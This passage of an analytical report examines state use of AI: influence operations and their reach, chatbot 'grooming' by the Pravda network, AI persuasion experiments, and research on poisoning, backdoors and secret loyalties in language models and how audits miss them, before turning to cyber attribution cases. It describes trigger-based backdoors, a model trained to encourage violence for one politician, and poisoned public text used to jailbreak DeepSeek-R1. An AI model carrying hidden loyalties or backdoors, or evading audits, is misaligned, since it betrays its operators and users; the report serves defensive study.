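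The operations that reached more people generally used an audience that someone else had built. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had founded. The scripts presented pro-Russian and anti-French talking points as the work of a local station. No Bell had little success on Facebook, where its largest page had about 3,000 followers, but several African news websites published Godsin's articles.

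OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. A Category Four operation gets into mainstream media, and higher categories require evidence of, for example, an effect on policy.

| Operation | Suspected origin or sponsor | Accounts and outlets | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
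| Rybar posts | Rybar network, Russia | Accounts on X and Telegram; main channel has 1.4 million subscribers | 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch (Category Three) |
| No Bell | Probably Russia | Facebook pages and African news sites | Largest page had about 3,000 followers (Category Four, low end) |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Russian state | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Daily broadcasts (Category Four) |
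| Russian state newsrooms | Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | About 2,000 views for one matched post; other text went on air |
| Burke Institute | Russia | A website, social media accounts and about a dozen Telegram channels | Typically 10,000–20,000 followers per channel (Category Three, low end) |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Chinese law enforcement | Almost 200 accounts removed | At most 4 views per YouTube video and 108 per image on Pixiv |
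| Posts on US data centres and tariffs | China | Fake X accounts, number not given | Little or no engagement (Category One) |
| Three propaganda offices | Iranian state | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Spread by channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards (Category Three) |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front charity | Several platforms, no confirmed effect on policy (Category Three) |

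The Iranian operation had less reach than its operators wanted. One of the offices, which runs Iran's cultural attachés abroad, wrote that their role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The operators planned to work in 20 languages, and during the 2026 war one of them attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND. But the distribution that Anthropic describes in most detail was on Iranian platforms, to Persian speakers in Iran.

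These ratings are the companies' own judgements of how far content spread, not of how it affected people. Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation once the content is published. The table may also miss careful operators who run open-weight models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes posts that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and a related network that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked user data. OpenAI has a stake in this case because it depends on data centres and might want to portray criticism of them as foreign. It admits that hardly anyone engaged with the posts, which makes the report more credible, and acknowledges that the operators were exploiting real public concern.

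A high view count may be fake. The Malaysian service let users choose how many artificial views an account should get, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. An AI agent told to maximise views could meet its target with artificial views alone, even if no one saw the content.

Some operations may need to persuade only one moderator or a few diplomats. The Chinese user described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. X restricted his account, but OpenAI could not confirm why. The UAE's operator wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the UAE. In its report, Anthropic states in one place that the speakers delivered the testimony and in another that this is unconfirmed.

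### Writing for chatbots

Operators could also solve the distribution problem by getting a chatbot with millions of users to repeat their story. This may be the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The network covers 49 countries through 150 web domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an audit by the company NewsGuard in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network writes nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

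Few people read it. The Decoder notes that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. So much text for so few readers suggests that it is meant for machines. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming, after the large language models behind chatbots. The researchers who coined the term describe this motive only as a "potential intent" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network as "almost certainly" intended to shape chatbots' answers.

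A false story can enter a chatbot's answers through training data or through a live web search. DFRLab found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Developers filter this archive, so finding an article there does not prove that a model learned from it, but DFRLab also reports signs that some models had absorbed the material. Live search is the quicker route, and it works best on topics that few reliable sources have covered, which researchers call data voids. Lawfare explains that once fringe sites have repeated a false story often enough, a chatbot that searches for the topic may summarise it.

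Audits differ on how often chatbots repeat Russian disinformation. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers, according to McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a later academic audit, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. According to UTS (2025), only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

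The audits used different prompts, and NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network was pushing, so its higher figure isn't surprising. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to gaps in reliable information rather than manipulation. But *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) raises the possibility that an operator could look for such gaps and fill them. Running the same prompts with web search switched off would help show whether a false story came from training or search. Neither audit estimates how many ordinary users ask the kind of question that produces a false answer.

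If the Pravda network's sponsor only wants to make chatbots less trustworthy, the operation is closer to sabotage than to persuasion. A government that could build a secret loyalty into a model would not need to rely on gaps in what the web covers.

### Persuasion in experiments

An AI model can be very persuasive once it has somebody's attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking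 to a machine.

Compared with the control group, the AI models moved people's ratings by about 13 points. The human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

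The coaching took about eight hours, and the debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so an operator would lose little by lying.

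The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers again contacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, participants who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than anyone else. The researchers suggest that the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI.

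In the experiments, the AI also did not have to win people's attention, which is where most of the real operations failed. Participants had agreed to the conversation and were paid about £12 an hour, whereas someone scrolling through X can ignore a 294-word reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

### Whether AI personas can find their own audience

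Some researchers expect coordinated AI personas to overcome this difficulty. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that swarms of cooperating AI agents could manipulate beliefs across whole populations by imitating how people behave in groups. For example, 50 AI personas might join an online forum, chat about ordinary things for months and then begin to agree with one another about a war. Other members may conclude that most people think this way, even if no single post is very persuasive. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) discuss the risks for Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. Some of the Russian operations with the widest reach took place there.

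The opposing view is that distribution is still the main constraint. The Rybar posts support this, as does Anthropic's finding that most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, and that platforms may introduce stricter identity checks as AI improves. The two camps overlap, since Christopher Summerfield is an author of both the swarm warning and the persuasion experiments.

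The failures so far are weaker evidence against swarms than they appear. Most operations in the table used AI to write posts or plans, not to run personas that built relationships by themselves. The cloned activist came closer, but he already had his own contacts. The French agency used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on its articles and make them look popular, but this attracted hardly any real readers. Anthropic shut the operation down early, so it is unclear whether more time would have helped.

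The disagreement is easier to see in a rough formula for an operation's lasting effect:

$$E = N \times s \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of people reached, $s$ is the average shift in each person's opinion, and $d$ is the share of the shift that remains months later. In the experiments, $s$ was 12.9 points and $d$ was about 0.15, so a thousand such conversations would leave a total shift of about 1,900 points. A post seen by 150,000 people would have the same total effect if it moved each of them by just 0.09 points and its effect faded at the same rate. Persuasive personas are therefore most valuable if they can get thousands of strangers to talk to them, and the experiments don't test whether they can.

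When platforms remove a network, they could count the real users who followed each fake account or had a long exchange with it, leaving out the network's own accounts. They could then compare AI-run personas with human-run ones of the same account age and initial follower count. If the AI personas attracted many more real people, distribution would be less of a bottleneck than it now looks. If they didn't, their better conversation would do little to help the operation.

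That would show how many people the personas reached, but not whether the personas influenced them. To measure influence, researchers would need to survey people who encountered the personas and similar people who didn't, preferably with exposure assigned at random. A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues came fairly close for Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election. They matched surveys of about 1,500 Americans with the posts respondents could have seen. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. However, people rather than AI ran those accounts, and exposure was not random.

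Repeating the study for AI personas would require data that platforms rarely share. It would also miss private messages, where a persona like the cloned activist operates.

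## Tampering with a rival's AI systems

A government can tamper with a rival's AI system to make it work badly or serve someone other than its owner. Researchers have done simple versions of both with models they trained themselves. No state is publicly known to have done either to a model in everyday use, although a few odd findings in deployed models have raised suspicion.

### Sabotage and subversion of a model

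*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two kinds of attack on a model. In model sabotage, an attacker lowers the model's abilities, while in model subversion, an attacker plants behaviour that makes the model advance the attacker's interests. Rovner and colleagues make the same distinction between wrecking an organisation and steering it.

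A sabotaged model might reason less well, or use more computing power for the same work. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice this fairly easily, because they regularly test what their models can do. That seems right for general damage but too optimistic for narrow damage. fast16 falsified simulations of only one kind of explosion, and a model that made mistakes only about one type of centrifuge would still score as well on ordinary tests.

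Subversion can be as crude as a political slant in all of a model's answers. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works in every test but fails to fire at targets with a certain marking. Such a drone is both sabotaged and subverted, so the categories overlap. The most ambitious form of subversion is a secret loyalty, in which the model itself looks for ways to help the attacker.

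A national AI system would be an attractive target because a small error in its estimate of how likely its government is to be blamed for a covert operation could decide whether the operation goes ahead. A rival that secretly raised these estimates might prevent operations against itself. If it lowered them, it could lead the other government into operations that investigators would probably trace.

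### Where tampering could enter

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer trains the model on smaller, mostly private collections to make it useful and safe. The model's weights, a very large file of numbers, store what it has learned. The developer runs the model on its servers, usually with added written instructions, and later updates it.

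| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Public text and code | None inside the company | Filters may remove it, and later training may weaken its effect |
| Post-training data | Training examples and ratings of answers | Usually an insider or a contractor | The company may keep records of the change |
| Training software | The code that runs the training | An insider or a network intrusion | Other engineers may find the fault |
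| Weights | The whole file, by swapping it for a doctored one | An insider or a network intrusion | A comparison with the original exposes the swap |
| Updates | Data for later training, including text that an older model wrote | An insider or a tampered older model | The next update may undo the change |
| Deployment | The written instructions | An insider or a network intrusion | Users may notice odd answers |

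A change at the last stage can be clumsy. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once, and nobody has linked the change to a state.

Banerjee and Aarne worry most about training data. Poisoning public text requires no access to the developer, but they compare it to "spray and pray" because the attacker can't know whether a developer will collect the text or what the model will learn from it. Text planted for an American company could also end up in the models of the attacker's own country, much as NotPetya reached Russian companies. An insider who changes post-training data has far more control but is easier to catch.

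### How little poisoned text is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

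Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to a spy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complicated as stealing data. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than today's leading models. Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they say it suggests that a few documents can poison a model of any size.

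It also matters whether a backdoor survives the rest of a model's training. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text of three small models, then trained each one on clean data as an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program the attacker chose.

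They tried two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary detail that the victim's own files would supply, such as a company's name. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to find a way to put into the agent's input. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts. The figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text.

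| Model size | Ordinary detail | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. They also did about as well as clean models on ability tests, so those tests didn't reveal the tampering. The ordinary trigger would suit a state well, because it picks out one organisation and requires no access to that organisation's computers. But one success in 32 attempts is useful only to an attacker who can wait, and not to one who needs a drone to fail on a particular day.

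This attack took much more text than the gibberish attack. A tenth of a per cent of the training text was 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in those 250 documents. With that amount, the backdoor still worked sometimes on the largest model, but much less reliably than Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues' success rates rose with model size in every set-up, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue.

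Filters help less than one might expect. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. That is a lot of work for one person, but a state could produce enough text, since the pro-Kremlin Pravda network has published far more than that in a single year. It is less clear that a state could get the text into a developer's training data and past a filter it has never seen.

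### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The paper's first example of a principal is an adversary nation-state. A model that openly follows its government's instructions is therefore not secretly loyal, however much harm it does abroad.

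According to Forethought's summary of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, loyalties differ in what activates them and in how much the model decides for itself. The simplest kind is a backdoor that benefits a particular party, in which a password makes the model do one fixed thing. In the broadest kind, the model looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation and chooses its own methods. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a loyalty this broad, and Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities it would require.

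In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and was considering violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the models were trained to encourage it. Otherwise they were trained to behave like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to activate it, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the activating condition, and at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

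For comparison, they planted a simple backdoor, a fixed phrase that made the model output a declaration of love for the politician. It worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000. This supports Kwon's *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, which argues that a general goal is harder to plant than a link between a trigger and an action. A reader objected that a model has already learned a lot about famous people and their aims, so the attacker has little to teach it. In one experiment, harmless details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his dog's name, were enough to make a model answer as him. Kwon conceded that his wording was imprecise but stood by the claim.

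An attacker could also plant a different loyalty from the one it intended. Lamerton and Roger saw a mild case of this when they left out the examples that taught the model when to refuse. The model then showed the same loyalty in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones with similar politics. A state whose planted loyalty spread this way would help politicians it never meant to help, and would be more likely to be caught.

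### Whether audits find a planted objective

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by talking to the models and having them complete prepared texts. With each technique, they varied how much the auditor knew. An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties found nothing, and the detection rate was still zero for every technique and every model when the auditor was told what activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate was 17 per cent, from directly questioning the mid-sized model, and many techniques still found nothing. Each rate comes from only 30 attempts, so the small differences between techniques mean little.

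An auditor who knew both the politician and the activating condition did better, but even then some untampered models gave answers that looked loyal. Auditors can account for this by running the same test with other names. With everything disclosed, the mid-sized model showed loyalty to the right politician in 18 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for four others. An auditor who suspects the right principal and condition can therefore confirm a loyalty, but few auditors will start with that much information.

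Checking the training data worked better. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 randomly chosen training conversations from each data set and rated how worrying they were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned when an eighth of the data was poisoned, and 1 of 3 when the share was about 3 per cent. Lamerton and Roger reasonably say that one such find is enough to start an investigation. However, a sample of 100 would almost never include one of the 250 documents hidden in the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Other researchers have produced poisoned data that a filter missed even after they gave it a description of the attack.

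Auditors have been better at finding hidden behavior when they could see inside the model. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. In 2024, other Anthropic researchers showed that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could reveal when a planted backdoor was about to act. Nobody knows how well these measurements work when an attacker has trained the model to evade them.

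These results imply that a government is at a disadvantage when it checks a rival country's model. A government that can only reach the model over the internet is in the same position as the team that failed. It can examine the weights of an open-weight model, but developers rarely publish the training data, which was the most useful evidence in these experiments.

### What people have found in deployed models

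Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on models are already happening, and their main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the model later let users get around its safety rules. If the published account, which Pliny co-wrote, is accurate, one person can influence a major company's model from outside the company. The case doesn't show that the model had a hidden objective, and no state was involved.

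Another case looks more like a loyalty, though not a hidden one. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4 search for Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. Kwon and colleagues cite this behaviour without claiming that anyone planted it. xAI said it was unintended and that the model had apparently reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or its owner thought.

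The most widely discussed evidence concerns Chinese models. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model on its own machines, so the refusals came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

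Deliberate sabotage is a poor explanation for the flawed code. Industrial plants in Tibet are in China, and a Chinese saboteur would have little reason to weaken them. Two months earlier, CrowdStrike had told the Washington Post that 22.8 per cent of the answers had flaws when the request was for industrial control software and named no customer, so the type of software may account for part of the increase. The figure was highest, at 42.1 per cent, when the customer was Islamic State, which other countries would also have reason to sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code.

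It suggested instead that the flaws were a side effect of training. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to react badly to certain names may also make it write worse code when a prompt includes them. Other researchers have seen the reverse: models trained to write insecure code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. An unusual detail in a prompt might also simply distract a model. One could test this by giving American and European models coding tasks for groups that their own developers disapprove of. If their code also got worse, the flaws would be weak evidence of a cause specific to China.

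The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that someone had inserted into their task. Weak safety training would explain this second result as well as intent would. The Center belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but the political slant is unsurprising, since Chinese law demands it and Chinese training text reflects censorship.

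The slant can still help the Chinese government abroad. But it comes from a developer following its own country's published rules, and foreigners choose to use the product, which is different from breaking into a rival's training data. The slant also isn't secret enough to count as a loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic bias the least worrying form of subversion because anyone can find it by asking the same questions repeatedly, though they concede that people will disagree about which answers are neutral.

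### Whether defenders have the advantage

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. He is careful to say "easier" and not "easy". A loyalty has to come from someone, and most of his five reasons follow from that:

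- Defenders can plant loyalties in their own models, study the traces and then look for the same traces elsewhere.
- An attacker will probably direct an AI research agent to do the work, so defenders can monitor what people write to such agents.
- One attacker is unlikely to get into every company, so a government can have models from different companies check one another.
- Once defenders identify an attacker, they can lock that person out.
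- Only a limited number of principals are plausible. Banerjee counts about 25 that deserve high priority, and 500 to 2,000 more if one includes every insider with access to the training systems.

Lamerton and Roger's results weaken the most appealing of these, the short list of principals. The auditor has to guess the activating condition as well as the principal, and each combination needs a batch of tests. With 25 principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 tests per combination, that makes 50,000 tests, and with 2,000 principals it makes 4 million. Even an auditor who knew the principal usually found nothing. Lamerton and Roger therefore think auditors would have to rank the candidates and accept that they can't test them all.

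The other advantages are weakest against states. Banerjee admits that a company can't fire or prosecute a foreign intelligence service, and he expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI can do AI research by itself. A state can also study published audit methods and keep adjusting the loyalty it plants in a model until the model passes. Comparing models from different companies works only if the companies are at a similar level and the attacker gets in through just one of them. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead, and poisoned public text could reach all of them because they collect much of the same web text.

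Tampering is also difficult for the attacker. Unless the loyalty is added at the very end of training, it has to survive the training that follows, and Banerjee thinks this would require the model to resist correction. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived without the model resisting correction, but it was a fixed command rather than a goal. A state also needs to know that its tampering worked, and any test it can use might also help the defender.

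Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that foreign adversaries might plant secret loyalties in AI systems, but that the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk because they already control the training. An audit that looks only for Chinese or Russian influence in an American model would miss a secret loyalty to the developer's chief executive.

### Protecting a model

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and which version of the model it went into. They help investigators find out why a model misbehaved, and they let a company retrain from a version it still trusts. But a complete record of training would be too large to store, and Banerjee and Aarne say that someone still needs to invent a practical way to keep one.

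A simpler measure is to compare the weights in use with a fingerprint of the approved version. This would expose a swapped file, but it can't show that the approved version was free of tampering. NotPetya arrived through genuine software updates, so checking that the updates came from the developer would not have protected customers.

Access controls address insider tampering by requiring more than one person to approve changes to the data, the filters or the released model. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters between teams, so that no single insider can design text that passes all of them. They admit that this slows the work and could produce worse filters. Such rules also need to apply to senior executives, who can often override security controls or explain away unusual access.

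Independent audits are much more useful if the auditors can examine the weights and the training data. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private specialists try to poison the companies' models. A company that missed the poisoning would learn where its defences fail, but catching it would teach the company less, since a state might use a method the specialists hadn't thought of.

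Because no audit is conclusive, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend treating every model as possibly compromised by giving it narrow tasks, isolating it from important systems and monitoring what it does. A government can also buy from several suppliers and have one model review another's code. These precautions don't require knowing who tampered with a model or whether anyone did, so they would also catch some of the flawed code that DeepSeek-R1 probably wrote by accident.

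## How investigators identify the state behind an operation, and what AI changes

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, was behind it. A government needs attribution before it can impose sanctions or retaliate, though it can repair a damaged system or isolate a suspect AI model without it. AI agents weaken some of the clues that investigators use, mainly the habits and code that distinguish one group of hackers from another. They also create new evidence, such as records of what the operators asked a model to do. So far, AI has hindered attribution less than some researchers claim.

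### From technical traces to a public accusation

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan gave the standard account in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). Investigators ask how the attack worked, then what kind of attacker could have carried it out, then who was responsible and why. Someone then has to decide what to say in public. Rid and Buchanan argue that no technical procedure can identify the attacker automatically. The quality of the answer depends on the investigators' skill and time, on the attackers' mistakes, and on how much the victim's government cares about the case.

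Investigators start with technical traces, such as malicious files, log entries and the addresses of servers the intruders used. When several intrusions share enough of these traces, analysts treat them as the work of one group and give it a name. Each company does this separately, so Cisco calls one Russian group Static Tundra, while CrowdStrike calls it Berserk Bear and Microsoft calls it Ghost Blizzard.

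A group in this sense is only a pattern in the data, and investigators still have to identify the operators. That usually takes a different kind of evidence, such as phone records, passports or intercepted messages. In the case of the attacks on Ukraine's grid, US prosecutors named six officers and their unit.

The operators may not be officers at all. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) lists intelligence services, criminals, self-proclaimed hacktivists and private companies among those who carry out Russia's cyberattacks. A criminal may be following orders, selling stolen data to a ministry, or simply working in a country whose police leave him alone. Investigators need to know which before they can call the operation a state's. (Whether the law then holds the state responsible is a separate question.)

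A government that is sure which state was responsible may still keep it to itself, to protect a source, to avoid pressure to retaliate or to wait until its allies are ready to join in. In July 2026, the French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) blamed Unit 61240 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for targeting email accounts at the armed forces ministry since 2017. This public accusation came nine years after the first attacks, but the delay reveals little about when France first knew who was behind them.

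### The false flag at the 2018 Olympics

A false flag is evidence that attackers plant to shift blame to someone else. The best-known example in cyber operations is Olympic Destroyer, malware that struck during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It took down the Wi-Fi, the official website and much of the ticketing system. Technicians had most services running again by the next morning.

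The part of the malware that wiped data resembled code from Lazarus, a North Korean group. One file also contained a hidden header, a record of the software used to build a program, that exactly matched the header of an earlier Lazarus file. Other researchers found fragments that looked like the work of Chinese groups. In the first weeks, experts could therefore blame different countries, each with some evidence.

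Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header described development tools years older than the ones used to build the file, so somebody must have copied it from the North Korean malware. This removed the best evidence against North Korea but didn't identify the attacker. Unnamed US officials had by then told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible. Michael Matonis of the security company FireEye reached the same conclusion by ignoring the malware and tracing the booby-trapped documents and servers that the attackers had used to get in. One of the web addresses had also appeared in the 2016 intrusions into US election systems. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged GRU officers with the attack in the same indictment that covered NotPetya.

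The attackers had carefully forged one kind of evidence but neglected another. A false flag is much harder to maintain when the malware, servers, timing and motive all have to point to the same innocent country. An AI agent could make part of this easier by reading everything companies have published about Lazarus and copying the group's methods, but it couldn't easily obtain the group's servers.

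### Who attacked Poland's energy system

In Poland on 29 December 2025, during snow and hard frost, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the grid operators. At the heat plant, security software blocked malware meant to destroy the data on the plant's computers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson.

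Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in mid-January that Russian intelligence services might be involved in a cyberattack targeting the country's energy grid but gave no hard evidence, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. Over the next two weeks, three teams of experts named Russian groups, but they didn't all name the same one.

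| Who | Date | Group | Russian agency | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESET, a Slovak security company | January 2026 | Sandworm | GRU | Malware similar to Sandworm's (medium confidence) |
| Dragos, a US industrial security company | January 2026 | Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm | GRU | Medium confidence |
| CERT Polska | 30 January 2026 | Static Tundra, also known as Berserk Bear | FSB | Servers and hacked routers |
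| Britain and EU member states | 13 July 2026 | Centre 16 of the FSB | FSB | Official statement |

ESET obtained a copy of the malware, DynoWiper. It reported a "strong overlap" with earlier destructive attacks by Sandworm, the GRU group that attacked Ukraine's grid, according to TechRider.ro's *Celebra grupare de hackeri Sandworm, asociată GRU, ar fi atacat cibernetic infrastructura*. Dragos linked the attack on Poland's power grid to Electrum, a Russia-affiliated group, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*.

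CERT Polska examined the same malware and thought the resemblance too weak to attribute the attack to Sandworm. The script that launched DynoWiper used a technique known from Sandworm, but it shared no code with Sandworm's tools. CERT Polska relied instead on the attackers' route through hacked servers and Cisco routers. Network traffic data led to more hacked devices with almost identical characteristics, and the way these devices communicated largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra. CERT Polska's chapter on attribution doesn't mention the FSB, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that analysts link Static Tundra to the FSB's Centre 16.

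The infrastructure pointed to Static Tundra, but nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by that group, while Sandworm had a long record of them. European Pravda's *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб’єкти* (2026) quotes John Hultquist of Google as saying that if Static Tundra was responsible, it had moved from spying to destruction. Both groups may have taken part. ESET's second report still connected the malware to Sandworm but allowed that others could have carried out other parts of the operation, and CERT Polska could not establish whether Sandworm was involved.

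This disagreement barely weakened the case against Russia. Suppose an analyst sees a 60 per cent chance that Static Tundra acted alone, a 35 per cent chance that Sandworm was involved and a 5 per cent chance that it was somebody else. The analyst is then 95 per cent sure that Russia was responsible, but much less sure which group was. Identifying the group matters more for other purposes, such as deciding whom to sanction or judging whether the FSB has become more aggressive.

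Britain and the EU attributed the attack to the FSB in July, more than six months after it happened. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that they also imposed their first coordinated cyber sanctions. The EU's list had nine people and four entities, and Britain's had 24 names (Ormiston 2026, *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign*). OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that Centre 16 itself was not on the EU's list. Governments can use intercepts and informants that security companies lack, so their agreement with CERT Polska is additional evidence, though outsiders can't tell how much of that evidence is independent.

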